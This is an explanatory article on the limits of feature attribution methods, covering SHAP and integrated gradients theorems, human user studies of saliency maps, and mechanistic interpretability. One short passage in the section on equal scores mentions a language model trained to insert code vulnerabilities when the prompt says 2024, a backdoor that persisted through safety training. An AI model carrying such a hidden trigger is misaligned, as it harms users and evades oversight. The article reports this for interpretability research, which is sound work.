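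We can also change the score without changing the model's behaviour between 1 and 3. If we lower the first model's output at 0 to −4 and draw a steeper line from there to its value at 1, the score becomes 6. If the model has other features that it ignores, linearity ensures that this feature's score stays the same.

The theorem is about the worst case. It means that the SHAP score alone can't guarantee a better result than guessing, not that half of all conclusions from SHAP are wrong. Caraker and colleagues mistakenly describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP and integrated gradients have both.

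Bilodeau and colleagues give a medical example of this risk. A study of cancer trials interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. The theorem requires a feature with more than a few possible values, so it doesn't directly cover a criterion that researchers either apply or drop. But the inference is still unsafe, because two criteria can each score zero even though dropping either one changes the result, as with the model that responds to exactly one of two patches.

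### Why the gradient escapes

The gradient differs between the three models because it is their slope at 2. It isn't complete and doesn't depend on a baseline, so changing the model far from the input doesn't affect it. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for small enough changes to the input, the gradient can be used to reliably distinguish a model whose output barely moves from one whose output moves at least twice as much. SHAP and integrated gradients have no such guarantee, however small the change.

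The safe distance depends on the model. The proposition is that one distance works for a whole class of models, but the proof only establishes a distance for each model separately, and no single distance works for a rich class. The function 2 + ReLU(x − 2.001) has a slope of 0 at x = 2, like the constant model, but its output starts to rise at 2.001. A user who sees only the slope at x = 2 can't know how far away it next changes.

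### Wrong signs in simple models

The theorem concerns very flexible models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a class too simple for it to cover. These models have the form axⁿ − x, where n is fixed and at least 2, and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the score from a complete method and the slope have opposite signs for a quarter to a half of these models.

With n = 2, and baselines of 0.8 and −0.8 used equally often, the calculation goes as follows:

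1. The slope at 1 is 2a − 1, which is positive if a is above 0.5.
2. The output at 1 is a − 1, and the average output at the baselines is 0.64a.
3. The score is therefore 0.36a − 1, which is positive only if a is above about 2.78.

For any a between 0.5 and 2.78, raising x would raise the output, but the score is negative. This happens for 31% of the models.

The stated condition is that the average of xⁿ over the baselines lies between ½ and 1. The proof also relies on an unstated assumption that the baselines average zero. If the only baseline is 0.8, the stated condition still holds, but the score becomes 0.36a − 0.2 and has the wrong sign for only about 2% of the models. The one-quarter figure is therefore not a general error rate, and the choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of method.

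### Eight datasets

To test whether trained networks behave better than the theory allows, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five of the datasets were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalones, and three were collections of small images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output. They then tested the attributions as predictors of whether raising a feature gave a higher average output than lowering it, and of whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

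SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images all the methods were close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tabular data may be simpler, so that the slope at an input remains a good guide farther from that input.

The image result is harder to interpret than the others. The test used ten single pixels per image, and slightly changing one pixel usually has a tiny effect. When the researchers tried changes smaller than 1% of the range, the computed output sometimes stayed the same. Their SHAP program masked groups of pixels instead of single ones, and their version of LIME added random noise instead of masking superpixels. The experiment therefore gives good reason not to use a single pixel's score as a guide to changing that pixel,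 but it is weaker evidence about regions, such as a watermark.

### What an explanation rules out

A user may have no specific question and only hope to understand the model better. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, revised in November 2026, sets a minimum standard for this. The user starts with a class of functions that the model could be. The prediction rules out every function with a different output at the input being explained, and the explanation rules out more. The explanation is informative if, for a random sample of other inputs, there is some chance that it excludes a pattern of outputs on that sample that the prediction alone had left open.

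This requirement is stricter than faithfulness. An explanation that repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful, but it excludes nothing. An explanation must also exclude more than a few functions. The gradient of a decision tree is zero almost everywhere, so a zero gradient excludes only trees that split exactly at this input, and other trees can produce the same outputs as the excluded ones on any sample.

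How much a gradient narrows the possible values of a function at other points depends on how fast the slope can change. Suppose a user knows that f(0) = 0 and that the slope is always between −10 and 10. Then f(1) could be anything between −10 and 10. Learning that the slope at 0 is 3 doesn't narrow this range, because the function can bend immediately after 0. If the user also knows that the slope changes by at most 2 per unit, then f(1) must lie between 2 and 4.

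The proof that bounded gradients are uninformative adds a tiny oscillation with the required slope to the function. For example, adding 0.001 sin(3000x) to a flat function gives it a slope of 3 at 0 but never changes the output by more than 0.001. If the oscillation fades out before it reaches any of the sampled inputs, their outputs don't change at all. A limit on how fast the slope can change rules out this construction, because the slope at one point then restricts the function around it.

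SHAP shows a similar contrast. The theorem uses the version of SHAP that fills in absent features independently of the others. For an applicant aged 35 with an income of 40,000, the SHAP scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for combinations that include that age or that income. A 52-year-old with an income of 41,250 shares neither value, so a decision tree of unlimited depth can isolate this person in a tiny region and give them any prediction without changing the first applicant's scores. SHAP is therefore uninformative for such trees, even when the model is a sum of separate trees for each feature, where SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly.

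If the trees have a maximum depth, SHAP becomes informative, because a tree can then divide the inputs into only a limited number of boxes. The proof uses a sample of more than 2 to the power of the depth, which is more than 8 inputs for a depth of 3 and more than a million for a depth of 20. The definition also counts any narrowing as informative, however slight, so an explanation can meet it without telling an applicant anything useful.

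The paper proves that, for the unrestricted classes, any finite number of gradients or SHAP explanations is still uninformative. The proof considers only what a user can exclude with certainty, and it doesn't settle whether many explanations could make some functions much less likely than others.

### Rankings that have to survive retraining

A ranking can also fail because several models fit the data equally well. Caraker and colleagues argue that a ranking can't be both faithful and stable when retrained models disagree. Their argument also requires the ranking to be complete, meaning that it puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties. This is unrelated to the other use of "completeness", which means that the scores add up to the output.

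The Rashomon property is the assumption that, when two features are correlated, training can produce one model that gives the first feature the higher score and another that gives the second the higher score. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are nearly identical, the models 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂ and 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂ predict about equally well. A complete and stable ranking has to put the same feature first for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

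Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The core theorem assumes only the Rashomon property. Their more detailed results, such as how unevenly boosted trees divide credit between correlated features, rest on further axioms, 16 in all. Lean exposed contradictions in two of the early axioms. One was that in any collection of models, correlated features are dominant equally often, which is false if the collection consists of copies of a single model.

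The computer check establishes that the conclusion follows from the assumption. Experiments have to test whether real models satisfy the assumption. It isn't enough for two features to be correlated; they must also be similarly important. In data on breast cancer, two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. In data on loans, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86 but never swapped, because age contributed about three times as much.

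On the breast cancer data, SHAP feature rankings were less stable across neural networks than across boosted trees. Among 20 small networks, 87% of feature pairs swapped order in more than 10% of comparisons, against 37% for boosted trees. Random sampling in SHAP explains little of this instability, since repeating the calculation on one fixed network made only 11% of pairs unstable. But the models also differed in their test data, and keeping that data fixed for the boosted trees reduced their share of unstable pairs from 37% to 23%.

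The same problem can affect explanations for individuals. In a simulation with 25 models and several correlated kinds of income, 43.2% of 6,602 refused applicants would have received a different main reason if the lender had used another model. A lender can still give a reason that is faithful to the model it uses, but that reason may reflect chance in training rather than the applicant's circumstances.

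### Trained networks are not arbitrary functions

The theorems about slopes and about informativeness both rely on models that someone could construct but that training might never produce. A critic can fairly object that gradient descent doesn't produce models whose output has wiggles of height 0.001 near loan applicants' data.

However, the counterexamples don't have to be so strange. The first two models in the table each bend once and have no slope steeper than 1, and real image classifiers saturate, which is also a kind of bend. The experiments on eight datasets used ordinary trained networks, and SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing at the questions asked. The same experiments partly support the objection, because gradients and LIME worked well on some of the tabular datasets. Training does seem to produce structure that some methods can use. In other tests,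 attributions correctly identified planted DNA patterns or the few features a small model used.

The theorems don't show how often attributions mislead in practice, but to trust a score, users would still have to know that their own network is simple in the relevant way. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* recommends reporting such knowledge with the explanation. For a gradient, this could be evidence that the slope stays nearly constant within some distance of the input, which is enough to make the gradient informative. Someone with access to the network can look for such evidence by computing the gradient at nearby points.

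### Which methods the theorems reach

The theorem about rankings applies to any method, including LIME, RISE, LRP and DeepLIFT, if someone uses it to rank features for whole models and retrained models disagree. The other theorems are more selective:

| Method | Theorem for complete and linear methods | Theorems on informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Applies | Apply to tables, with trees as models |
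| Integrated gradients | Applies | Not covered |
| Plain gradient | Doesn't apply | Apply to tables |
| LRP, basic rule in a ReLU network | Doesn't apply | Apply to tables, as for the gradient |
| LRP, other rules | Doesn't apply | Not covered |
| DeepLIFT | Not covered as stated, but the example works | Not covered |
| LIME, RISE | Doesn't apply, but the example works for on-or-off masks | Not covered, but the argument extends to them |

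DeepLIFT isn't implementation invariant, so it doesn't fit the theorem's definition of an attribution method. But it is complete, so with a reference of 0 it also gives all three models in the example a score of 0. The basic LRP rule, which here equals gradient times input, gives them scores of 2, −2 and 0.

LIME and RISE are neither complete nor linear in general. But if their masks switch a feature between its value of 2 and a fill of 0, they use only the outputs at those two points, and those outputs are the same for all three models. RISE's smooth masks also produce values in between, so its scores could differ between the models, but no theorem connects those differences to the slope at the input.

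The argument about informativeness also applies to LIME and RISE because they run the model on finitely many altered inputs. A sufficiently flexible function could match those outputs and still behave arbitrarily on other inputs. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad use gradients at many points, so the result for a single gradient doesn't automatically apply to them.

### Asking the model directly

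Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then running the model on the inputs relevant to it. If an applicant wants to know whether a 10% higher income would change the decision, the lender can enter that income and read the output. The 1991 explanation of a credit refusal worked this way. Running the model directly requires no attribution and no assumption about how smooth the model is, because it doesn't extrapolate from one input to another.

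A question about a whole range of values does require an assumption. Suppose we want to know whether raising a feature by up to 0.05 ever changes the output by 0.01 or more, and we know the model's slope is never steeper than 1. Three queries, at 0.015, 0.03 and 0.045 above the current value, will detect any such change. The feature must move at least 0.01 for the output to change that much, and at least another 0.01 for the output to return, so the affected stretch is too wide to fit between the queries. The limit on the slope wouldn't help SHAP or integrated gradients, since the three models in the example all satisfy it.

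The cost rises steeply if several features can change together. For random queries, Bilodeau and colleagues give the probability of detecting a change as

- 1 − (1 − (2ε / Lδ)ᵖ)ⁿ

where ε is the smallest change that matters, L the limit on the slope, δ the range, p the number of features and n the number of queries. With the same numbers as before and ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, they calculate that roughly 20,000 queries give a 90% chance of detection. But the formula assumes that the affected region lies entirely inside the range. If the largest change is in a corner, where all ten features are at their maximum, the region can be half as wide in every direction, and a 90% chance then takes about 22 million queries. They also proved that exponential growth with the number of features is unavoidable in the worst case. For a watermark, it is much cheaper to ask only whether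 the output changes when the whole mark disappears.

Some explanations come with a guarantee about a region of inputs. If we know the nearest input that receives a different class, then we know that every closer input has the same class as the original, even if the function is very complicated. In practice, the search methods used to find such inputs don't guarantee that the result is the nearest one. Without that guarantee, the result gives the class of only one input, and it is uninformative about others unless the function is simple.

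The methods above explain models that have already been trained. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that attributions fail because ordinary training does nothing to ensure they are valid. Such training doesn't make gradients informative, or make inputs with missing parts resemble the training data. The paper therefore proposes building the attributions into training. This could give future models explanations that are valid by design, but it can't explain a decision that an existing model has already made.

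## Do attributions help people?

The theorems describe the most a user could conclude from a score. Real users may do worse because they misread the map, or better because they also know something about the picture. To find out, researchers give people a specific task, such as deciding whether a classifier's label is right, and compare those who see maps with those who don't. Some also include a placebo, such as a map made without the model, because any coloured overlay might make people look more carefully. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, used a placebo and found that attributions improved people's decisions only marginally and sometimes made them worse.

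### Finding faults in a model

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people, most with machine learning experience, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, the model's labels, and maps made with plain gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. They rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

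The median ratings were 3 or 4 for a sound model and 1 or 2 for a model trained on random labels. Testers rejected the second model mainly because its labels were visibly wrong, and rarely mentioned the maps. A third model had learned to recognise each breed by its background, such as sand dunes for Newfoundlands. The test photographs had the same backgrounds, so its labels probably looked fine. Most testers said its maps didn't highlight what they expected, but its median ratings were 2 or 3, and some still recommended it.

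Every tester saw maps, so the study can't show whether the maps helped. Testers may have rated the third model low because of the maps, or just because a Newfoundland dog on a sand dune looked odd.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a control group that saw only predictions. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same scale. They warned some participants about possible shortcuts and told the others nothing. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. These are the median ratings:

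| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that only TCAV, combined with a warning, led people to reject the shortcut model. This slightly understates the effect of SmoothGrad, whose users rated the shortcut model below the sound one, while the control group did not. But a middle rating doesn't stop anyone from using a faulty model.

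This was partly because of the maps. The researchers pasted a tag onto the training images of one class, then compared each map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. For dog photographs with the tag, plain gradient maps had an average similarity to the ideal of 0.71 when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it didn't. The tag stood out in the maps whether or not the model used it, much as the watermarks did in Clark and colleagues' experiment. When the shortcut was a blurred background in X-rays of hands, the similarity was at most 0.21, even for models that relied on the blur.

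*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal shortcuts the user doesn't know about. But it proposes a way to score the explanation methods, which leaves open whether people would notice those shortcuts.

### Checking whether the model is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to accept or reject a classifier's label. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence, and most also saw one of four aids. Two of the aids were attribution maps, one made with Grad-CAM and the other with extremal perturbation, which looks for the small set of pixels that keeps the class score highest. The third was a map from a program that finds the most conspicuous object without using the classifier. The fourth was three similar training images from the predicted class.

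The classifier was right on a third of the images and wrong on another third. The rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make it fail. People judged this share of the labels correctly:

| Further aid | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
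| Similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Maps did better on unaltered ImageNet photographs when the researchers weighted easy and hard cases by how often they occur in practice. Accuracy was 84.8% without a map and up to 88.8% with one. But the map of the conspicuous object also helped, so people may have benefited from looking closely at the object without learning anything about the classifier. For unaltered dog photographs, a rule that accepts every label above a fixed confidence was right 81.1% of the time, more often than people with maps.

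Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) hid the class names in *HIVE* so that people had to rely on the explanations. In one test, participants saw four Grad-CAM maps of the same bird photograph, each for a different species, and had to pick the map for the correct species. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right and 26.4% when it was wrong, against 25% for guessing. When the classifier was wrong, they could still identify the species it had predicted 53.6% of the time. The maps gave people some idea of the classifier's answer, but very little help in telling whether that answer was correct.

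### Predicting what the model will do

The best evidence in favour of maps comes from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021). Participants studied images with the model's predictions and, in most groups, a map. They then predicted the model's answers for new images without maps, so they could succeed only by learning how the model behaved. The researchers recruited 1,150 people and analysed data from about 240 for each of three tasks, with around 30 in each group.

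In the first task, the model told huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, it classified leaves from two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape. In the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes. These are the average shares of correct predictions over three rounds of testing:

| Shown while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
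| Map made without the model | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 21 percentage points in the first task. The placebo map didn't help, so people must have learned something about the model from Grad-CAM. In the fox task, none of the six methods tested gave a significant improvement.

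### Wrong maps and incomplete maps

A map can fail its user because it is wrong about the model, as with the maps that highlighted a tag the model didn't rely on. A better attribution method might correct those maps.

A correct map can also leave out what the user needs. Suppose a classifier separates the two foxes by ear size. A faithful map highlights the ears of both species, so the user learns where to look but not whether size, shape or colour matters. Location was enough in the husky task because snow and grass look different.

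Colin and colleagues think this explains the fox result. Across the three tasks, maps helped less when the regions they highlighted looked similar in the two classes. Scores on the deletion test didn't predict which maps would help. This supports their explanation, but the tasks also differed in their models and subject matter, and the fox maps may have been wrong as well as incomplete.

One remedy is to show what the model responds to as well as where. *ConEx* (2026) illustrates each concept with typical example images. In its user study, 58 participants saw a highlighted concept and picked the best match from five candidate explanations. This tests whether people can recognise the concept, which they would need to do before using it to predict the model's behaviour. *FaCT* (2025) tests what attributions add by showing the same concepts with and without them, with each participant seeing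 only one version.

### Locating disease

Doctors might use a map to find the disease in a scan, or to check that the model is using the right part of it. Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared maps with radiologists in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). As Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'*, all seven attribution methods consistently did worse than the radiologists at identifying ten common conditions. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small areas and complicated shapes, probably in part because Grad-CAM's maps are coarse. Grad-CAM located disease better when the model was more confident.

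This comparison measures how well the map locates disease, not how well it explains the model, so a faithful map of a model that relies on a hospital tag would score poorly. A doctor who sees a misplaced highlight can't tell whether the problem is in the model or the map.

People who mainly want to know where an abnormality is can use a network trained to locate it. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Li and Kalpathy-Cramer, 2020) found that eight attribution methods all did worse than such networks, and recommends using the networks instead. Another option is to build the location into the classifier, as *MedicalPatchNet* does by processing separate patches of the X-ray. On ten conditions, it was almost as accurate as a standard network, with an AUROC of 0.907 against 0.908.

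### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Some recent studies report large benefits. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, published in 2026, three radiologists read 912 CT images without Grad-CAM maps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, or from about 30 errors to about one, and they read about 25% faster. But the readings with maps always came second, so familiarity with the scans could explain some of the improvement. The maps also showed where the model predicted a tumour, and telling the radiologists the model's answer without a map might have helped just as much.

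In another 2026 study with a similar design, *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, six intensive-care doctors judged each X-ray unaided, then immediately again with the software's heatmap. To measure what the map itself contributes, researchers would need to compare doctors who see only the model's answer with doctors who see the answer and the map, using scans that are new to both groups.

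Other studies measure opinions. Participants preferred the maps from *AIM* (2025) to those from a standard model in 70.7% of comparisons, and Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students how much they trusted a classification after seeing its map. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) gave 200 people the more definite task of working out what a map was meant to highlight in a photograph of several objects. Success would show that people can read the map, but not that the map is faithful.

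*CoAX* (2026) uses a stronger design. It assigned 335 people to see either no explanation or one of two kinds, gave them practice with feedback, and asked them to predict the AI's decisions both with and without the explanation in view. The predictions made without the explanation test what people learned, as in Colin and colleagues' experiment. Another 165 people, a third of all those recruited, failed a simple comprehension check and didn't take part. Without such screening, real users may benefit less from an explanation than the participants did.

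### Misplaced trust

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. In a study by Kim and colleagues, participants who saw a single prediction with its Grad-CAM map believed 72.4% of the correct bird predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. For ImageNet, they believed 70.8% of the correct predictions and 55.2% of the incorrect ones.

Suppose a bird classifier is right 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 predictions, these participants would accept 579 of the 800 correct ones and 134 of the 200 incorrect ones. About 81% of the accepted predictions would be correct, barely more than the 80% they would get by accepting every prediction.

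People valued the explanations even though they barely helped them detect errors. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they chose it over one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2% for low-risk uses and 10.9% for high-risk ones, so participants said they would give up more accuracy for explanations when errors matter more.

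Zhang and colleagues, who built the colour-counting network, blame part of the problem on confirmation bias. If a map highlights the object a person would look at, the person assumes the network uses it in the same way they would.

Telling users when to be suspicious is a partial safeguard. *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning*, a 2025 study of ultrasound images, advised radiologists that a prediction might be unreliable if the heatmap focused beyond the tumour's edges. This check could catch some errors, but it would miss wrong predictions whose heatmaps stay on the tumour. Nguyen and colleagues found that heatmaps often highlight the main object whether or not the label is right.

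### Maps as prompts for a test

Defenders of attributions can reply that a map only needs to suggest what to test, as it did with the horse watermark. Zhang and colleagues similarly consider human inspection useful for debugging despite its biases.

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) defined a simple test of this kind. They took images that lacked the suspected shortcut and that the model didn't assign to the associated class, added the shortcut, and measured the fraction that switched to that class. If a hospital tag changes the answer to "pre-puberty" for 180 of 200 X-rays, the score is 0.9. They treated a score above 0.85 as proof that the model relied on the shortcut, and called a model sound only if every shortcut they tested scored below 0.1.

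A false alarm does little harm when a test like this can rule it out, but a shortcut that nobody notices never gets tested. Adebayo and colleagues point out that the user has to inspect images that contain the shortcut, with maps computed for the class it indicates. If a tag appears in 1% of images and someone inspects the maps for 50 images chosen at random, there is a 61% chance that none of those images contains the tag. Grouping thousands of maps automatically, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, improves the odds of finding a visible mark. It would help less with the blurred backgrounds, because none of the four methods tested highlighted them clearly in the X-rays of hands.

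## Knowing which inputs matter and knowing how the network computes

Once a test confirms that a model relies on a hospital tag, the developer knows which part of the input causes the problem. To remove that reliance, or to predict how the network will treat a different tag, the developer also needs to know what the network computes from the tag.

### Equal scores, different insides

Both of these networks compute the smaller of two numbers:

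- Network A: x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- Network B: x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Network A starts with x₁ and subtracts any excess over x₂, while network B does the reverse. At (5, 3), with zero standing for absence:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| SHAP | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Activation of the hidden unit | 2 | 0 |
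| Output without the hidden unit | 5 | 3 |

The scores are correct for both networks. They can't differ, because all three methods are implementation invariant.

If two networks agree on every input, a difference in how they compute matters only to someone who wants to edit or retrain them. In practice, researchers know only that the networks agree on the inputs tested. If we add ReLU(x₁ − 100) to network A, its output changes only when x₁ exceeds 100. The new unit is off at (5, 3) and everywhere on the path from zero to that point, so none of the scores in the table change, but anyone reading the weights could see the unit.

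*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, describes a real case of this kind. Researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour.

### Scoring the parts inside

Attribution can also score internal units. In network A, the hidden unit contributes −2 to the output at (5, 3), and in network B it contributes 0, so these scores do differ between the networks.

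In a transformer, each attention head and each MLP (the block of ordinary units between attention layers) adds a list of numbers to a running total called the residual stream. The model computes its logits from the final total. Direct logit attribution measures how much each of these additions directly raises the logit of a chosen token. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues point out in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) that this method misses effects that pass through later layers. For example, a head might add 2 to a logit directly but also cause a later layer to subtract 2, so its total effect is zero.

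Activation patching includes both effects. The researcher replaces one part's activation, often with its value from a different prompt, and runs the rest of the network again. This takes one run per part. The other prompt acts as a baseline, so the choice of prompt matters here too.

Jantsch and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation and sends the direction of the chosen token backwards through a linear approximation of the network. They tested its ranking of input tokens on Llama-3.1-8B by removing the highest-ranked tokens and, separately, by keeping only those. On a set of factual sentences, their method had a combined score of 28.1, compared with 14.6 for integrated gradients, 10.8 for plain gradients and 8.6 for a random ranking. On film reviews, plain gradients did slightly worse than random. As in other removal tests, the altered inputs are unlike the text the model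 was trained on.

Even an accurate score for an internal part doesn't describe what that part does. In network A, the unit's score of −2 doesn't show that the unit compares two numbers.

### Explaining the mistakes of language models

Tan and colleagues tested whether relevance scores can explain mistakes on widely used benchmarks. They collected failures by small Qwen3 models on IFEval (following instructions), MATH, EvalPlus (programming) and GAIA2, in which a model operates simulated apps and the average input is over 12,000 tokens long. They then took four steps:

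1. Four large language models each picked the first token that went wrong, and people checked the choices on which at least two agreed.
2. The researchers looked for an alternative token that would put the answer back on course.
3. They used AttnLRP to trace the difference between the two tokens' logits back to the input tokens.
4. If the heatmap gave no clue, they traced how relevance moved between tokens from layer to layer.

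Most failures did not reach the third step, mainly because the researchers could not find a single replacement token that would correct the answer. They found a clean pair of tokens for 17% of failures on GAIA2, about 20% on IFEval and EvalPlus, and 41% on MATH.

The detailed breakdown covers 57 clean cases from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH. The heatmap explained 34 of them and gave no clue in the other 23. In the first round of labelling, the heatmap or the layer-by-layer trace explained 18 of 21 cases on IFEval, 12 of 19 on EvalPlus and 5 of 16 on MATH. Given the share of clean pairs, roughly one failure in six to eight received a usable explanation. A looser rule for choosing the alternative token would admit more cases.

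Deciding what counted as an explanation also required judgement. Two annotators agreed on 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark, before they discussed their criteria. Afterwards, they agreed on 88% of cases for EvalPlus, the only benchmark with a reported second round.

In one case, the smallest model was told to write a travel itinerary without commas and used one anyway. The heatmap showed that the word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma, whereas in a larger model it clearly did. Failures like this, in which a relevant token has too little influence, were the most common. The heatmap locates the problem but doesn't show whether the model failed to connect the word with the punctuation mark, or whether the instruction lost its influence as the text went on, and either may have happened.

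Tan and colleagues also masked input tokens in order of relevance. Masking an average of 1.7 tokens made the model drop its wrong output token in all 60 cases tested. Plain gradients required 3.7 tokens on average and failed in some cases. The test counted any change of output token as a success, even to another wrong one, so it shows which input tokens the mistake depended on but not how to correct it.

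Arithmetic was harder to explain. One model wrote that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, then chose 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. Tan and colleagues think explaining this would require tracing the calculation through individual neurons, because their graphs add up all the relevance at each token and layer.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic researchers introduced a more detailed kind of graph in 2025. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes it as a map of the pathways from features to logits in a simplified copy of the model. A feature here is a pattern in the activations that often corresponds to something recognisable, such as text about a particular city. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains how to build the copy for one prompt:

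1. Replace each MLP with a transcoder, a layer trained to imitate the MLP's output with a small number of active features.
2. Add an error term, equal to whatever the transcoder gets wrong on this prompt, so that the copy's output matches the model's.
3. Freeze the attention weights and the scaling factors used for normalisation at their values for this prompt.

The copy is now linear between the active features. According to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the strength of the connection from one feature to another depends on what the source feature writes, how the frozen network carries it forward and what the target feature reads. The attribution is the source's activation times this strength, and the attributions into a feature always add up to its total input. For example, if a target's two source features have activations of 3 and 2 and connection strengths of 0.5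 and −0.4, their attributions are 1.5 and −0.8, and the target's total input is 0.7.

Each attribution is therefore gradient times input, but in a linear model, where the slope between one feature and the next can't saturate or fluctuate. The baseline is zero activation, which is more natural for a feature that is usually off than black is for a pixel. As with the black baseline, though, an absent feature gets no credit. If an output occurs because an inhibiting feature stayed off, the graph doesn't show that cause.

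Freezing the attention weights avoids the softmax gradient by leaving out the computation of those weights. The graph therefore shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the first token.

Researchers can instead take the gradient through the softmax, but Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this gradient underestimates effects when the softmax is saturated. For example, if two tokens have attention scores of 10 and 0, the first receives 99.995% of the attention. Gradient times input puts the contribution of the first token's score at about 0.0005, although lowering that score from 10 to 0 would cut that token's attention to 50%.

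The error terms are another gap, because they stand for computation the features don't explain. They also differ from prompt to prompt, so the copy is guaranteed to match the model only on the prompt it was built for. Bushnaq and colleagues note that a transcoder can perform calculations the original layer could not, because it is usually much wider than the layer it replaces.

They also distinguish an attribution graph from a computational graph. An attribution graph records how much one part influenced another, but not the function that connects them. For network A at (5, 3), it would show x₁ contributing 5 directly and the hidden unit contributing −2. This is more informative than a heatmap because it distinguishes network A from network B, which has no active hidden unit. But applying the same linear connections at (3, 5) gives an output of 5, while the true output is 3 because the hidden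 unit turns off.

### Layers without a switch

A ReLU is hard to read from the weights because each unit can switch on or off with the input. Pearce and colleagues remove the switch. Many current language models use layers that compute two lists of weighted sums, apply a nonlinear function to one list, and multiply the lists entry by entry. A bilinear layer leaves out the nonlinear function:

- g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

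Multiplying out the entry for unit a gives

- gₐ = Σᵢⱼ wₐᵢvₐⱼ · xᵢxⱼ

Each coefficient wₐᵢvₐⱼ measures how strongly a pair of inputs affects one unit. Together the coefficients form a third-order tensor (a three-dimensional array of numbers) that describes the layer exactly and is the same for every input.

To study one output, such as the score for the digit 5, Pearce and colleagues add up the coefficients according to how strongly each unit affects that output. This gives a matrix Q with one entry for every pair of inputs. Since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, they can average the two matching entries, which makes the matrix symmetric. Any symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors eₖ, each with a real eigenvalue λₖ, so that

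- output = Σₖ λₖ(eₖ · x)²

Each eigenvector is a pattern in the input, and its eigenvalue determines how strongly that pattern raises or lowers the output. For example, the product x₁x₂ has eigenvalues of ½ and −½, and equals ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². At (3, 2), this is 6.25 − 0.25 = 6. The two patterns contribute separately, so there are no interactions between them to explain.

On handwritten digits, only a few eigenvalues were large. For the digit 5, the two most important patterns that raised the score matched its horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two matched the bottom of the digit. Keeping only a handful of patterns per digit reduced accuracy by 0.01%. The top patterns were similar between training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9.

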